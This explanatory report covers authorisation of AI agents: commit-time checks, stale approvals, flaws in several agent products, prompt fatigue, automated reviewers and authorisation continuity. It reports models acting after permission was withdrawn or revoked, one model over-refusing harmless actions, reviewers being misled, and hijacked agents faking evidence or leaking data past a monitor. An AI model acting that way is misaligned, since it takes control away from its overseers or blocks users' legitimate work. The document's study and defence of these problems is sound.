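*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) proposes a project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) to show how existing identity standards apply to agents. The project would produce a practice guide with working examples built from commercial products.

Most of the concept paper consists of questions, including whether authorisation policies can change when an agent's context changes, for example when it gets access to new tools, and how to grant least privilege to an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict. One candidate standard, Next Generation Access Control, supports policy updates triggered by events, so it could in principle end a grant when a tool's description changes. The first phase covers agents inside a company and leaves out external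 agents from untrusted sources.

NIST's *Back to the Future*, a 2026 blog post about the project, is more definite. It recommends giving each agent its own identity, linked to the person or system it works for, and short-lived credentials limited to particular uses. It also points to two developing standards. Transaction tokens would carry the original permission along a chain of agents and narrow it at each step. AuthZEN gives enforcement points a common way to query an outside policy engine, so a harness could check the company's rules before each call instead of relying on its own settings file.

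These measures limit how long a grant lasts and who can use it. A forgotten permission would expire sooner, but a five-minute credential for `compose` works just as well with a rewritten tool as with the original. The project is also at an early stage. Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, counts more than 600 formal responses to the concept paper. According to NCCoE's *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the centre is still collecting comments and has not yet drafted a project description.

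### Five kinds of evidence at the last moment

Even when a system checks every request, some time passes between the check and the action's effect. The action can wait in a queue during that time, like the manager's messages about late orders.

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes commit-time authorisation, which moves the decision to the last point where a system can still withhold an action. The component that makes the action permanent, such as a database or a mail service, must have five kinds of evidence. The right-hand column applies them to a price quotation the agent is about to send.

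| Evidence | What it has to establish | In the mail example |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | A live permission covers exactly this effect | The manager approved this message and has not withdrawn her approval |
| Premise | The facts behind the permission still hold | The price list is the version she saw |
| Dependency | Everything that had to come first has finished | The accountant has confirmed the total |
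| Binding | The request is the same as the approved effect | Recipient, text and attachment all match |
| Eligibility | The route to the action is still open | Nobody has cancelled the subagent that is sending the message |

Every policy must require a grant and a binding. The other three are optional, and whoever writes the policy decides which facts they cover. A standing permission can still serve as the grant if its recorded scope covers everything in the request.

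The agent cannot supply the evidence itself, only the identifiers of its approvals. An adapter (connecting software that the service's owner trusts) fetches signed statements from the services that hold the facts. Santos-Grueiro's monitor, CommitGate, looks for a complete justification. A positive answer is provisional, because the manager could withdraw her approval a moment later. The final component therefore checks again and carries out the action in one indivisible operation. MITRE includes this among its remedies for the gap between check and use.

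This is harder when the approval and the action belong to different services, since neither can lock the other's records. The approval service then issues a reservation, a short-lived, single-use permission for one exact effect. The reservation still works if the approver withdraws approval after it is issued. If the reservation has a lifetime of τ and each service's clock is within ε of a common time, this exposure window lasts at most τ + 2ε. For a one-second reservation and clocks within a millisecond of the common time, the maximum is 1.002 seconds.

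### Two half-valid approvals

All five kinds of evidence must belong to the same justification. Santos-Grueiro shows why with an agent's attempt to change the status of a support ticket. Somebody gives approval 3 when the ticket is at version 7. The ticket then moves to version 8. Somebody gives approval 4 for version 8 and later revokes it, but nobody revokes approval 3.

| | Is the permission live? | Is the ticket at the version the approver saw? |
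|---|---|---|
| Approval 3 | Yes | No |
| Approval 4 | No | Yes |

A program that checks one column at a time finds a "yes" in each and allows the change. Every statement it relied on is genuine and current, yet no live approval covers the ticket at version 8. The mistake is to swap the order of two conditions. If J stands for a justification and k for a kind of evidence, the two tests are

correct: there is one J such that, for every k, J's evidence of kind k is valid

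wrong: for every k, there is some J whose evidence of kind k is valid

CommitGate prevents the mixture by requiring each signed statement to name the justification it belongs to. If approval 4 were still live, the change would go ahead under approval 4 alone, and the outdated approval 3 would do no harm. Santos-Grueiro verified this logic with a proof-checking program. The proof assumes that the services issue honest statements and never reuse an identifier. The mixture has appeared only in constructed tests, not among the real flaws that Santos-Grueiro collected.

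### Seventeen published flaws

Those 17 real flaws come from security advisories for three agent products, and all have a published fix. Thirteen concern OpenClaw, two Cursor and two Claude Code, so they are weak evidence of how common such flaws are elsewhere.

In five cases, an approval stayed in force after something it depended on had changed. Check Point reported a flaw in Cursor that let a colleague edit the command behind an approved server entry. The other four cases were in OpenClaw, where the change was to a script's contents, the program that a command name led to, the folder that a link pointed to, or the policy that applied to a queued action.

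In the other 12 cases nothing changed, but the approval had never covered what the product did. Cursor showed a command without some of its arguments, and OpenClaw applied an approval for one machine to another. One of the Claude Code flaws involved a plugin pinned to an exact version by its hash. If the plugin's repository had a branch with the same name as the hash, the program could use the latest code on that branch, so the hash worked as a name and did not bind the plugin to specific content.

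Checking more often would not have helped in these 12 cases, because the record and the action differed from the start. The products needed to record exactly what the user had approved and compare it with what was about to run.

### What models do when an approval disappears

An agent that learned of a change might stop by itself. Santos-Grueiro tested this with five models on 18 tasks that ended in a lasting change to some service. The instructions allowed the agent to make that change only while the approval and its conditions held. Partway through, the service's owner withdrew the approval or altered a fact it depended on. In some runs the agent received no signal, in some it received a notice with the result of the previous step, and in others it had a tool for checking the approval's status. The table counts the runs in which the agent completed the task without authority and nothing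 blocked it.

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

(Anthropic's service refused many of Fable's runs as possible cyber misuse, which is why its totals are smaller.)

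The first column makes the models look more careless than they were, because in 22 of the 36 runs the agent could not have discovered the change. In the other 14, it could have done so by rereading the record, and the models still went ahead in about half to nearly all of these runs.

Notices worked well for the three stronger models. Qwen did worse, partly because it sent the final request together with the preparation in 12 of its 15 failures, before any notice could arrive. The status tool helped only when the agent used it. GPT-5.6 Sol checked after the change in 34 of 36 runs and Sonnet in 12.

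A model can also be too cautious. In a separate test, the models saw a validation result and had to choose between acting and stopping. Qwen acted on 207 of 215 records marked invalid. GPT-5.6 Sol acted on only four of them, but it also stopped all 54 harmless actions. Its stated reason was the need for another check, which the test did not allow.

Ordinary measures of success do not detect this problem. On three customer-service tasks from τ-bench, a standard test for agents, Santos-Grueiro withdrew permission just before the first change. Four of the five models still completed every run and received full marks, because the scoring program checks only the final state of the database.

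### Enforcement in OpenHands and LangChain

Santos-Grueiro had OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, fix old bugs in a Python library and publish the result, and silently revoked the approval for publication after the agent had read it. GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet published in all 12 runs when the release service checked only that the code and its target were unchanged. With the full check, the service refused every time. The agent then published to a test site in 11 of those 12 runs, which its instructions suggested and for which it had separate permission, and stopped in the other. Qwen and Gemma rarely got as far as publishing, so their runs show little about either version of the check.

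The three models published code after the owner had withdrawn permission. All of that code passed its tests, and nothing was wrong with the work.

LangChain, a widely used toolkit for building agents, can pause for a person's approval, but it does not check again before carrying out the approved call. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, the facts changed between approval and execution, when the model had no turn in which to notice. LangChain carried out 28 unauthorised changes in 23 runs. An added check refused all 28 in matching runs. After a refusal, the four larger models always read the current record first, and later made 19 authorised changes and no unauthorised ones.

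One failure occurred without outside interference. All five models generated two change requests for the same ticket at once, and a person approved both while the ticket was at version 7. The first change moved the ticket to version 8, so the second no longer matched its approval. LangChain still made both changes, while the protected version blocked the second.

With the protection in place, there were no unauthorised changes, partly because the check and the scoring apply the same rule. The more useful findings are that existing frameworks do not make this check and that agents usually recover from a refusal.

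CommitGate added less than a millisecond on average to a complete operation of 47 to 57 milliseconds. Santos-Grueiro compared it with a simpler program that made the same checks, so this figure covers only the delay from CommitGate's own method. A system that makes no such checks today would see a larger share of the 47 to 57 milliseconds as added delay, which is still short compared with the seconds a model often takes to write a message. Competition for the same record has a larger effect. When 16 workers tried to change one ticket at the same time, one succeeded and the other 15 needed a new approval for the new version.

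### Trust in the policy engine and the monitor

A company that adopts these checks relies less on the agent and more on the systems around it. Rose and colleagues list subversion of the decision process among the threats to a zero-trust system. Commit-time authorisation depends on the monitor, the adapters, the services that sign statements and the component that acts. An attacker who controls the approval service can issue grants that look genuine.

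This is still better than trusting the agent, which regularly reads text from strangers. A policy engine can run a short, fixed program that takes no instructions from email. Santos-Grueiro's evaluator has 227 lines, so a person can review it in an afternoon. Dividing the evidence among several services also helps, because an attacker who can forge approvals still cannot make the ticket service confirm a false version number. But these parts receive updates like any other component. If a company approves its policy engine once and then lets it update automatically, it still has the problem of one-time approval, now in the component where a bad change would do the most damage.

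### Facts that nobody declared

The final check covers only what the policy lists. For the mail tool, a policy could list the hash of the definition for case (a), the installed packages for (b), the publisher's key for (c) and the model's version for (d). If it left one out, the corresponding change would go unnoticed, as it did in the manager's settings file. Commit-time authorisation does best on case (e) because the grant has to cover the exact effect, so an approval for drafts does not match a request to send.

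The published flaws show how much depends on the list. In 14 of the 17, the fix checks something that every commit-time policy requires. In the other three, someone would have had to think of the relevant fact beforehand: the script's contents, the program behind a command name, or the target of a link. All three are among the five approvals that outlived a change. Santos-Grueiro mentions a rival paper in which a reimplementation of the scheme allowed 44.5% invalid actions, and replies that the reimplementation used a different policy and a different final component. Either way, a company cannot assume its own version will perform like the tested one.

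Making an approval depend on everything has the opposite fault, because the check then refuses harmless actions. In the LangChain tests, approvals depended on the version of the whole ticket, so a change to a field the agent had never read caused 16 refusals across the five models. In another set of tests, the check refused all nine harmless actions when it used a single counter for each service, but allowed all nine when it used narrower facts.

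### Outages

Commit-time authorisation refuses an action if evidence is missing. This avoids the weakness of browsers that accepted a certificate when a revocation check went unanswered, but a fault in any supporting service can then block the action. Suppose an action needs statements from five services, each of which works 99.9% of the time and fails independently. The probability that all five are available is 0.999⁵, or about 99.5%, so an agent that attempts 200 actions a day would have about one refused each day on average.

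Longer reservations would let the agent keep working through short faults, but each extra minute would also let a withdrawn approval work for a minute longer. Santos-Grueiro did not test outages or recovery from them. For the manager, a late quotation is usually a smaller problem than a wrong one. But a hospital that uses an agent to page doctors might reasonably let messages through when the approval service is down.

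### Authorised actions that do harm

An action can have all five kinds of evidence behind it and still be a mistake. If the manager approves a quotation with the wrong price, the mail service will still confirm that it is the quotation she approved. A hidden instruction can also lead the agent to misuse a permission that is broad enough to cover the attacker's request.

The check must also run in a trustworthy component. Suppose the harness verifies the recipient and text of a message and then passes it to `postmark-mcp`. The request matches the approval, but the package then adds its blind copy. To stop this, the company's mail service would have to compare the final message, including all recipients, with what the manager approved, and the package would need to have no other way to send data out. Agents that operate a browser or desktop raise a similar problem because, as South points out,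 they bypass the interfaces where services normally check permissions.

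## The cost of asking again

A program can recheck an approval in a few milliseconds, but a person needs time to read the question and think about it. The office manager's agent sends 20 messages a day. If her harness prompted her before each one and she spent half a minute on every prompt, she would lose ten minutes a day and interrupt her own work 20 times.

The best argument for one-time approval is that a user would soon stop reading repeated prompts, so one careful decision at the start could be safer than many careless ones. After a few weeks of harmless prompts, she might turn them off, or click yes out of habit, in which case further prompts would interrupt her without protecting her.

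South illustrates this argument with an agent that manages an advertising budget. One instruction from a marketing analyst can lead to hundreds of changes to bids and campaigns within seconds. South warns that if each change needed consent, the analyst would approve them reflexively. The paper offers no measurements, but Anthropic and others have since published some.

### How many dangerous requests people stop

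Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The second post also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, and suggests that many people approve permission prompts by reflex.

The approval rate alone is weak evidence of this, because most requests are harmless. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the automated reviewer in OpenAI's Codex, which cannot get tired, approves 99.1% of requests to act outside the sandbox. It is more useful to know how many dangerous requests a reviewer stops.

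Anthropic tested how often people refuse a dangerous command, using 1,053 paid professional testers who worked on code in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the test measured. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

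Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused only six of the commands it allowed, so the reviewer and testers together would have blocked 943.

The testers were not risking their own code, and Anthropic published the result to explain why it was making the automated reviewer the default. The drop from 17% to 5% is consistent with fatigue, although testers who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start. Even so, real users could catch dangerous commands at three times the testers' rate of 13.6% and still miss most of them.

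### Users who turn the prompts off

Frequent prompts also encourage people to create broad permanent permissions. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line program had written a rule allowing some shell commands, and many of these rules covered everything run through Python or Node. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission prompts.

In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a small study of consent prompts, 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss prompts, and three said they read prompts carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling files. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of them, and prompts that did not explain a command's effects contributed to 31. The reports leave out sessions where nothing went wrong, so they cannot show how risky automatic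 approval is.

People also use automatic approval more as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

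Anthropic interprets this as a different kind of supervision, in which people watch the work and step in when necessary. But users most often interrupted to supply technical context or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow or doing too much (17%). A user who often corrects the agent's code may still miss a harmful command, or interrupt only after a message has been sent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving. Anthropic's usage data cannot distinguish these causes from growing trust.

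### Earlier research on warnings

Computer users had the same difficulty with older security prompts. In 2010 Böhme and Köpsell showed versions of a consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. People accepted more readily when the dialog resembled a software licence agreement. Felt and colleagues reported in 2012 that only 17% of participants paid attention to the permissions an Android app requested at installation. In a 2015 brain-imaging study, Anderson and colleagues found that activity in visual areas fell sharply the second time people saw the same warning.

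People do not ignore every warning. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, write that users click through more than 90% of browser warnings about insecure connections. The largest field study, by Akhawe and Felt in 2013, found that users continued past 70% of these warnings in Chrome and 33% in Firefox. The gap suggests that warning design matters, though the two browsers had different users as well as different warnings.

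### Calculating an interval

A simple model can show how often a check is worth its cost. Suppose each check costs c, harmful changes occur at a rate of r a day, and each one causes a loss of L a day until a check catches it. If the manager checks every T days, the checks cost c/T a day. As with a stolen certificate key, the average exposure is half the interval, or T/2 days. The total daily cost is

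c/T + rLT/2

Longer intervals reduce the first term and increase the second. The total is lowest when the two are equal, at

T = √(2c/(rL))

Suppose a check of the mail tool takes ten minutes of an employee's time and costs $5. A harmful change happens once in 500 days on average (r = 0.002) and costs $1,000 a day. These figures are invented to illustrate how much the interval between checks matters.

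| Interval between checks | Cost of checking per day | Expected loss per day | Total per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | $5.00 | $1.00 | $6.00 |
| 2.2 days (the best interval) | $2.24 | $2.24 | $4.47 |
| 7 days | $0.71 | $7.00 | $7.71 |
| 30 days | $0.17 | $30.00 | $30.17 |

The manager would have to guess r and L, but the square root reduces the effect of a wrong guess. If her estimate of the rate of harmful changes is too high or too low by a factor of four, her interval is off by a factor of two, and her total cost is only 25% above the minimum.

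The formula also shows when one-time approval is reasonable. If a tool only looks up public opening hours, a harmful change might cost $1 a day. The best interval between checks is then 71 days, so she doesn't need to schedule a check for a tool she will use for a month.

The model assumes that the loss builds up steadily and stops as soon as a check catches the change. If a changed tool can steal the whole mailbox in its first hour, a check two days later is too late, so the harness has to examine the change before the tool runs. The model also assumes that changes come at random, but an attacker who knew the schedule could make a harmful change just after a check. Finally, it assumes that a check never misses a harmful change, but tired people clearly do miss some.

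### When checks miss things

Suppose each check catches a harmful change with probability p, independently of the checks before it. On average it then takes 1/p checks to catch the change. The first comes after T/2 days on average and the others follow T days apart, so the mean exposure is

T/2 + (1/p − 1)T = T(1/p − 1/2)

At the 2.2-day interval, the mean exposure is 1.1 days if every check succeeds and 21 days if only one in ten does. The refusal rates in Anthropic's experiment concern dangerous commands rather than changed tools, but they give a sense of scale. A 17% rate would mean an average exposure of 12 days, and a 5% rate would mean 44 days.

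If each check has only a 10% chance of catching a harmful change (p = 0.1), the optimal interval between checks falls to about half a day. A manager with 20 such tools would face about 39 checks a day, which would probably make her less attentive and lower p further. Checking more often can therefore defeat its purpose. The calculation is also optimistic in assuming that checks are independent. Someone who misses a harmful sentence on Monday because she does not understand it will probably miss it again on Wednesday.

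### Checking only after a change

Most scheduled checks find that nothing has changed. If the mail tool changes once every 20 days and the manager checks it only when it changes, her checks cost $0.25 a day instead of $2.24. The expected loss is zero if the harness detects every change and holds it back until she decides, and if she catches every harmful one. With the figures above, about one change in 25 would be harmful.

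Neither condition is safe to assume. The harness can miss a change, such as new code on a remote server. She can also accept a harmful change by mistake, and then she won't be asked again until the tool next changes. Scheduled checks would give her more chances to catch the mistake.

She could combine the two methods. Suppose the harness detects 90% of harmful changes and she catches all of those. Scheduled checks then have to find only the remaining 10%, and the best interval between checks rises to 7.1 days. The total cost is about $1.66 a day, still well below $4.47. But the scheduled check must be able to find what the harness missed, for example by comparing the tool's answers with earlier ones, and such a check may cost more than $5.

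### Clearer prompts

A prompt that takes longer to read can be worth the time. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers make 960 decisions about an agent's requests, each shown in one of four displays. The plainest display gave a short description of the action. The fullest also showed the user's original instructions, the exact recipient and file, the relevant earlier steps, and a sentence on their combined effect, for example that the attachment contained data the user had wanted to keep private.

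People approved 55.0% of unsafe requests with the simplest display and 24.2% with the most detailed one. The median time per decision rose from 16 to 33 seconds, and approval of legitimate requests fell slightly, from 91.7% to 85.8%.

In the re-check model, if the time per check doubles and the catch rate rises from 45% to 76%, the minimum total cost barely changes, but the best interval between checks doubles. The manager would therefore see half as many prompts for about the same protection and cost, and this might help her stay attentive.

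Most of the improvement came from the extra information. Compared with a plain list of the same facts in time order, the full display reduced unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points. The 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. Half of the study's requests were unsafe, which probably made participants more suspicious than they would be at work. Even with the plainest display, participants stopped 45% of unsafe requests, compared with 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment.

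Showing only the differences also saves time. If the mail tool's description has one new sentence, the manager can read it in a minute instead of spending ten minutes on the whole definition. With one change every 20 days, her checks would cost less than three cents a day.

### Prompting by risk

A harness can also prompt the user only for actions that could do serious harm. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the tool calls through its public API are irreversible. If a harness prompted only for those, a user would see about one prompt for every 125 actions. The 0.8% figure is approximate because a language model classified the calls and Anthropic could not always tell whether an action was real or simulated.

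The office manager would benefit less than most, because sending an email to a customer is one of Anthropic's examples of an irreversible action.

*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated users who became more likely to approve with each prompt, and found that fewer prompts helped only if the remaining ones were the important ones. Rules that require approval based on risk can also leave gaps. In one of the paper's scenarios, an attacker split a payment into pieces small enough to need no approval, and succeeded every time. A limit on the combined amount stopped the attack completely.

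Narrower permanent permissions would reduce prompts too. The system in *Options, Not Clicks* limits each "Always Allow" to a boundary, such as a particular resource, and prompts the user again only when an action falls outside it.

### Automated reviewers

In April 2026, Wang and colleagues found that none of 21 agent products had screening that adapts to risk. OpenAI released its automated reviewer for Codex that month, and Claude Code's auto mode does a similar job.

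Anthropic's reviewer works in two stages. A fast first stage gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, a slower second stage reasons before deciding. The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results, so neither can bias it towards approval. On 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees, the first stage alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5%, and both stages together blocked 0.4%. The second stage also lets through some dangerous actions that the first would have stopped.

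The number of dangerous actions that get through depends heavily on the test. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked Anthropic's reviewer with synthetic cases, and Anthropic then strengthened the reviewer. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an early independent test with deliberately ambiguous tasks.

| Reviewer | Test | Dangerous actions missed |
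|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | 17% |
| Claude Code | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| Claude Code | Commands shown to the 1,053 testers | 11% |
| Claude Code | Apollo's attacks | 12% before strengthening, 7% after |
| Claude Code | 128 ambiguous scenarios (Machine Heart) | 81% |
| Codex | Synthetic cases of an overeager agent | 9.7% |
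| Codex | Synthetic cases of hidden instructions | 0.7% |

The 17% comes from 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The 81% partly reflects what the reviewer checks, since auto mode allows file edits inside the project without consulting it. The companies ran or commissioned most of the other tests. Trębacz and colleagues also report that testers sometimes misled Codex's reviewer into approving commands, and they warn against treating the reviewer as a guarantee of security.

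In most of the misses Anthropic examined, its automated reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, it took a request to "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the project's history, or relied on the user's earlier approval of a similar action. An automated reviewer can therefore apply an old approval to something it never covered, just as a saved rule can.

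Auto mode would not catch most of Friday's changes to the mail tool either. Claude Code applies the user's saved rules before it consults the reviewer. It sets aside only rules broad enough to let the agent run any code. The manager's rule for `compose` is narrower, so her messages would go out without review. Even without that rule, the reviewer would receive an ordinary request to send a message, with nothing to show that the server now blind-copies a stranger.

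Automated reviewers are therefore a good replacement for prompts that people approve by habit, but not for careful human review. Anthropic advises people to keep reviewing high-stakes changes to important systems.

### Sandboxes

A sandbox reduces the possible loss rather than the cost of each check. If it cut the loss a harmful change causes from $1,000 to $10 a day, the model's best interval between checks would rise from 2.2 to 22 days, and the minimum cost would fall from $4.47 to $0.45 a day.

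In OpenAI's internal figures, 9,280 of 10,000 Codex actions stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. The automated reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer alternative in four of those seven cases and stopped to ask the user in three. With the sandbox but no automated reviewer, the user would have seen 720 prompts instead of three.

The operating system has to enforce the limits. Anthropic explains that in Claude Code's manual mode, the agent's file tools need permission to work outside the project folder, but without a sandbox, an approved shell command can write anywhere the user's account can. Sandboxes also need upkeep, because someone has to configure each new capability and make an opening for any task that needs the internet or the rest of the computer.

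A sandbox could keep the mail tool away from the manager's other files, but it would still have to let the tool send mail, so it could not prevent the harm from a message to the wrong customer. The mail service could reduce that harm by limiting how many messages the agent may send per day or which addresses it may write to. The manager would then need to check the tool less often.

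## Deciding in advance which changes an approval survives

If the office manager's mail tool changes once every 20 days, a prompt after each change takes little of her time. But an agent that rewrites itself can change dozens of times a day, for example by saving a note after each customer's reply, turning a successful series of steps into a skill, or rearranging its own workflow. Work would stop if the harness prompted her about every change, but if it never did, an agent whose instructions nobody had read would have the permissions she gave on Monday.

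Some research agents go further. Zhang and Zhang mention Voyager, which builds a library of executable skills as it works, and the Darwin Gödel Machine, which edits its own code. They also describe how text that an agent merely reads can come to steer it. A sentence on a web page may affect one answer, but if the agent saves it as a rule, it can affect every later task.

A person could instead decide, when she gives an approval, which later changes it will survive. (Regulators already agree change plans of this kind with the makers of some medical devices.)

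### The transition envelope and the effect ceiling

Zhang and Zhang call this problem authorisation continuity and divide it into three questions:

1. Did the agent or its task change in a way that matters to this grant?
2. If the grant is still valid, what should the agent be allowed to do now?
3. What may the agent never do under this grant, whatever evidence turns up later?

They answer the first question with a transition envelope, a list of the kinds of change the grant may survive. They answer the third with an effect ceiling, a limit on what may ever be done under the grant. An effect here is a result outside the agent, such as an altered file or a sent message. The user fixes both limits when she makes the grant, and only a new grant can replace them.

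The answer to the second question, the active authority, can change as the work goes on. If Qₜ is the set of effects the system proposes to allow at time t, and B is the ceiling, the active authority is whatever the two have in common:

Pₜ = Qₜ ∩ B

Suppose the manager's ceiling allows the agent to save drafts and write to existing customers. The agent starts a job that also involves writing to journalists, so the system proposes permission for all three. A monitor, a program outside the agent's control that stores the grants and checks each action, removes the permission to write to journalists. The monitor can always reduce the active authority, but it needs evidence of a kind named in the grant to increase it. Exchanging one permission for another counts as an increase.

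The monitor also labels each change it observes, for example as "new note" or "new tool". If the envelope doesn't include that label, the monitor suspends the grant before the next protected action.

| | The proposed effects are within the ceiling | Some proposed effects are beyond the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| The envelope covers the change | The grant continues | The grant continues without the excess |
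| The envelope does not cover the change | The monitor suspends the grant | The monitor suspends the grant |

If the envelope allows new notes but not a new model supplier, a switch of supplier suspends the grant, even if the agent's next action is only to save a harmless draft. This is because the manager approved the agent with the previous supplier's model.

### Six kinds of change

Zhang and Zhang list six kinds of change that can make a grant out of date, with a typical response to each.

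| Kind of change | Examples | Typical response |
|---|---|---|
| Control state | A new model, or an edited instruction, skill or memory | Measure the agent again, and continue only if the envelope covers the change |
| Capability | A new tool, network access or credential | Recalculate the active authority, then reduce it or request a narrow new grant |
| Delegation | A new subagent, or a new model for an existing one | Limit the subagent to what its subtask needs |
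| Task or phase | Moving from testing a program to releasing it | Give each stage its own permissions |
| Trust context | Text from an email becomes a saved instruction | Record where the text came from, and review it before any serious action |
| Enforcement | A weaker sandbox, approval rule or log | Stop, and accept such changes only from outside the agent |

The categories overlap. For example, an instruction saved from an email changes both the control state and the trust context. The list is meant as a checklist of what to re-examine, and the terms of the grant determine whether a particular change ends it.

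Changes to enforcement are the most serious because they can disable the checks on every other kind of change. An agent that can edit the file where its harness stores permission rules could grant itself any permission.

### A coding agent gains a networked test tool

Zhang and Zhang's main example is a coding agent that saves a new memory, gains a networked tool and then starts deployment, which means putting the finished program into use. Suppose the developer's grant has these terms:

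- **Active at the start:** read the project, edit its source files and run tests locally.
- **Ceiling:** all of these, plus sending test results to the company's report server and installing the program on a trial server.
- **Envelope:** new notes, tools from the company's own catalogue, and the move from testing to deployment.

The work then proceeds as follows.

1. The agent saves a note about a test that often fails. The envelope covers new notes, so the grant continues with the same active authority.
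2. The agent replaces its local test tool with one from the catalogue that also sends results to the report server. It can no longer finish the task without using the network, so the system proposes that permission. The ceiling allows it, and a colleague's confirmation supplies the evidence. The tool can now send results to the report server but nowhere else.
3. The tests pass and deployment begins. The model, notes and tools are the same as before, but the next action has more serious effects. The system proposes access to the trial server and to the live server that customers use.
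4. The monitor removes the live server from the proposal. After another confirmation, the agent can install the program on the trial server. The developer would have to issue a new grant for the live one.

If the test tool had come from an unknown publisher, the monitor would have suspended the grant at step 2. If the agent later returns to a local test tool and no longer needs network access, the monitor can withdraw that permission without asking anyone.

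### The non-amplification theorem

Zhang and Zhang prove that, under certain conditions, changes to an agent cannot produce effects beyond the ceilings the user has issued. They call this non-amplification. For an action a that the monitor allows when the agent is in state S, the proof is a chain of containments:

Eff(S, a) ⊆ Req(a) ⊆ Pₜ ⊆ B

The action's actual effects are among those it requested, the requested effects are within the active authority, and the active authority is within the ceiling. The result depends on four conditions:

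- Every protected effect has to pass through the monitor. An agent with a second, unmonitored route to the internet fails this condition.
- An action must do no more than its request states. The `postmark-mcp` package broke this condition by adding a hidden recipient to each message.
- Every active permission, including a subagent's, must lie within a ceiling the user issued.
- The agent must be unable to alter the monitor.

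Under these conditions, the proof takes one line. Building a system that meets them is harder, and Zhang and Zhang show how easily it can fail. In a variant of the coding example, the envelope does not cover new tools, but the harness loads a networked one without notifying the monitor. The agent then runs its tests, which it is allowed to do, and sends the output to the new tool's server. Only a local test appears in its request. The monitor applies its rules correctly to outdated information and allows the action. Each further test run sends out more data, so there is no limit on how much can leak.

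Claude Code can fetch a changed tool list mid-session, so a monitor for it would have to detect the new list before the agent could use it.

The theorem also doesn't rule out harm from two permitted effects combined. If an agent may read staff salaries and write to customers, it can send customers the salaries without exceeding its ceiling. To prevent that, the system would have to track where information goes.

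### Why an agent's own results cannot raise the ceiling

Many companies plan to give an agent more freedom as it proves itself. Zhang and Zhang accept this below the ceiling, but object to letting good performance raise the ceiling. The agent often produces the evidence of its performance by running the tests and writing the log, so an attacker who takes control of it through hidden instructions also controls the evidence. Good test results also show only that the agent is competent, not that it can resist an attack.

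Suppose a company has four stages of autonomy, from "suggest only" to "deploy alone", and promotes an agent to the next stage after it reports 100 clean runs. A hijacked agent can report 100 clean runs at every stage, so even on the first day the company cannot guarantee that the agent will stay below stage four. Zhang and Zhang prove that, in general, such a system guarantees no more than the highest stage the agent can reach through its own conduct.

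With a fixed ceiling on authority, false evidence can at worst activate everything below the ceiling, which the user has already accepted. Imperfect evidence, such as test results, is therefore good enough for deciding how much of that authority to activate.

A company that wants a stricter guarantee needs a condition the agent cannot satisfy by itself, such as a colleague's signature or an evaluation run by someone else. If stage three requires a signature, a hijacked agent can't get past stage two, so it never does the stage-three work that would give it evidence for stage four.

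Active authority also tends to grow over time, because old evidence stays on file. Zhang and Zhang suggest removing permissions that the agent has not used for a set number of steps. This reduces the typical risk but not the worst-case risk, since a hijacked agent can regain a permission the same way it first got it.

### Genuine evidence that no longer applies

Independent evidence can also stop supporting an approval. Suppose an outside laboratory tests a trading agent in June and signs a report that is valid for a year. In July the agent rewrites its memory and learns a new way to place orders. The report is genuine and has not expired, but it describes the agent as it was before those changes.

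Shajari therefore treats validity and applicability as separate conditions. Evidence is applicable if the agent and its surroundings still match the conditions under which somebody obtained it. Shajari's method, assurance-conditioned continuous authorisation, works out an agent's authority in four steps:

1. Select the evidence that is both valid and applicable.
2. Determine which claims it supports, for example that the agent executes orders reliably.
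3. Apply the organisation's policy to decide how much authority those claims justify.
4. Keep the result within the ceiling that the user or organisation has declared.

After the July change, the policy might still allow market analysis and simulated trades but require a person's approval for real orders. Retesting the changed agent could restore the rest of its authority. A transition envelope is less selective, because it suspends the whole grant when a change falls outside it. Shajari's method recalculates the authority without separately testing whether the grant survives.

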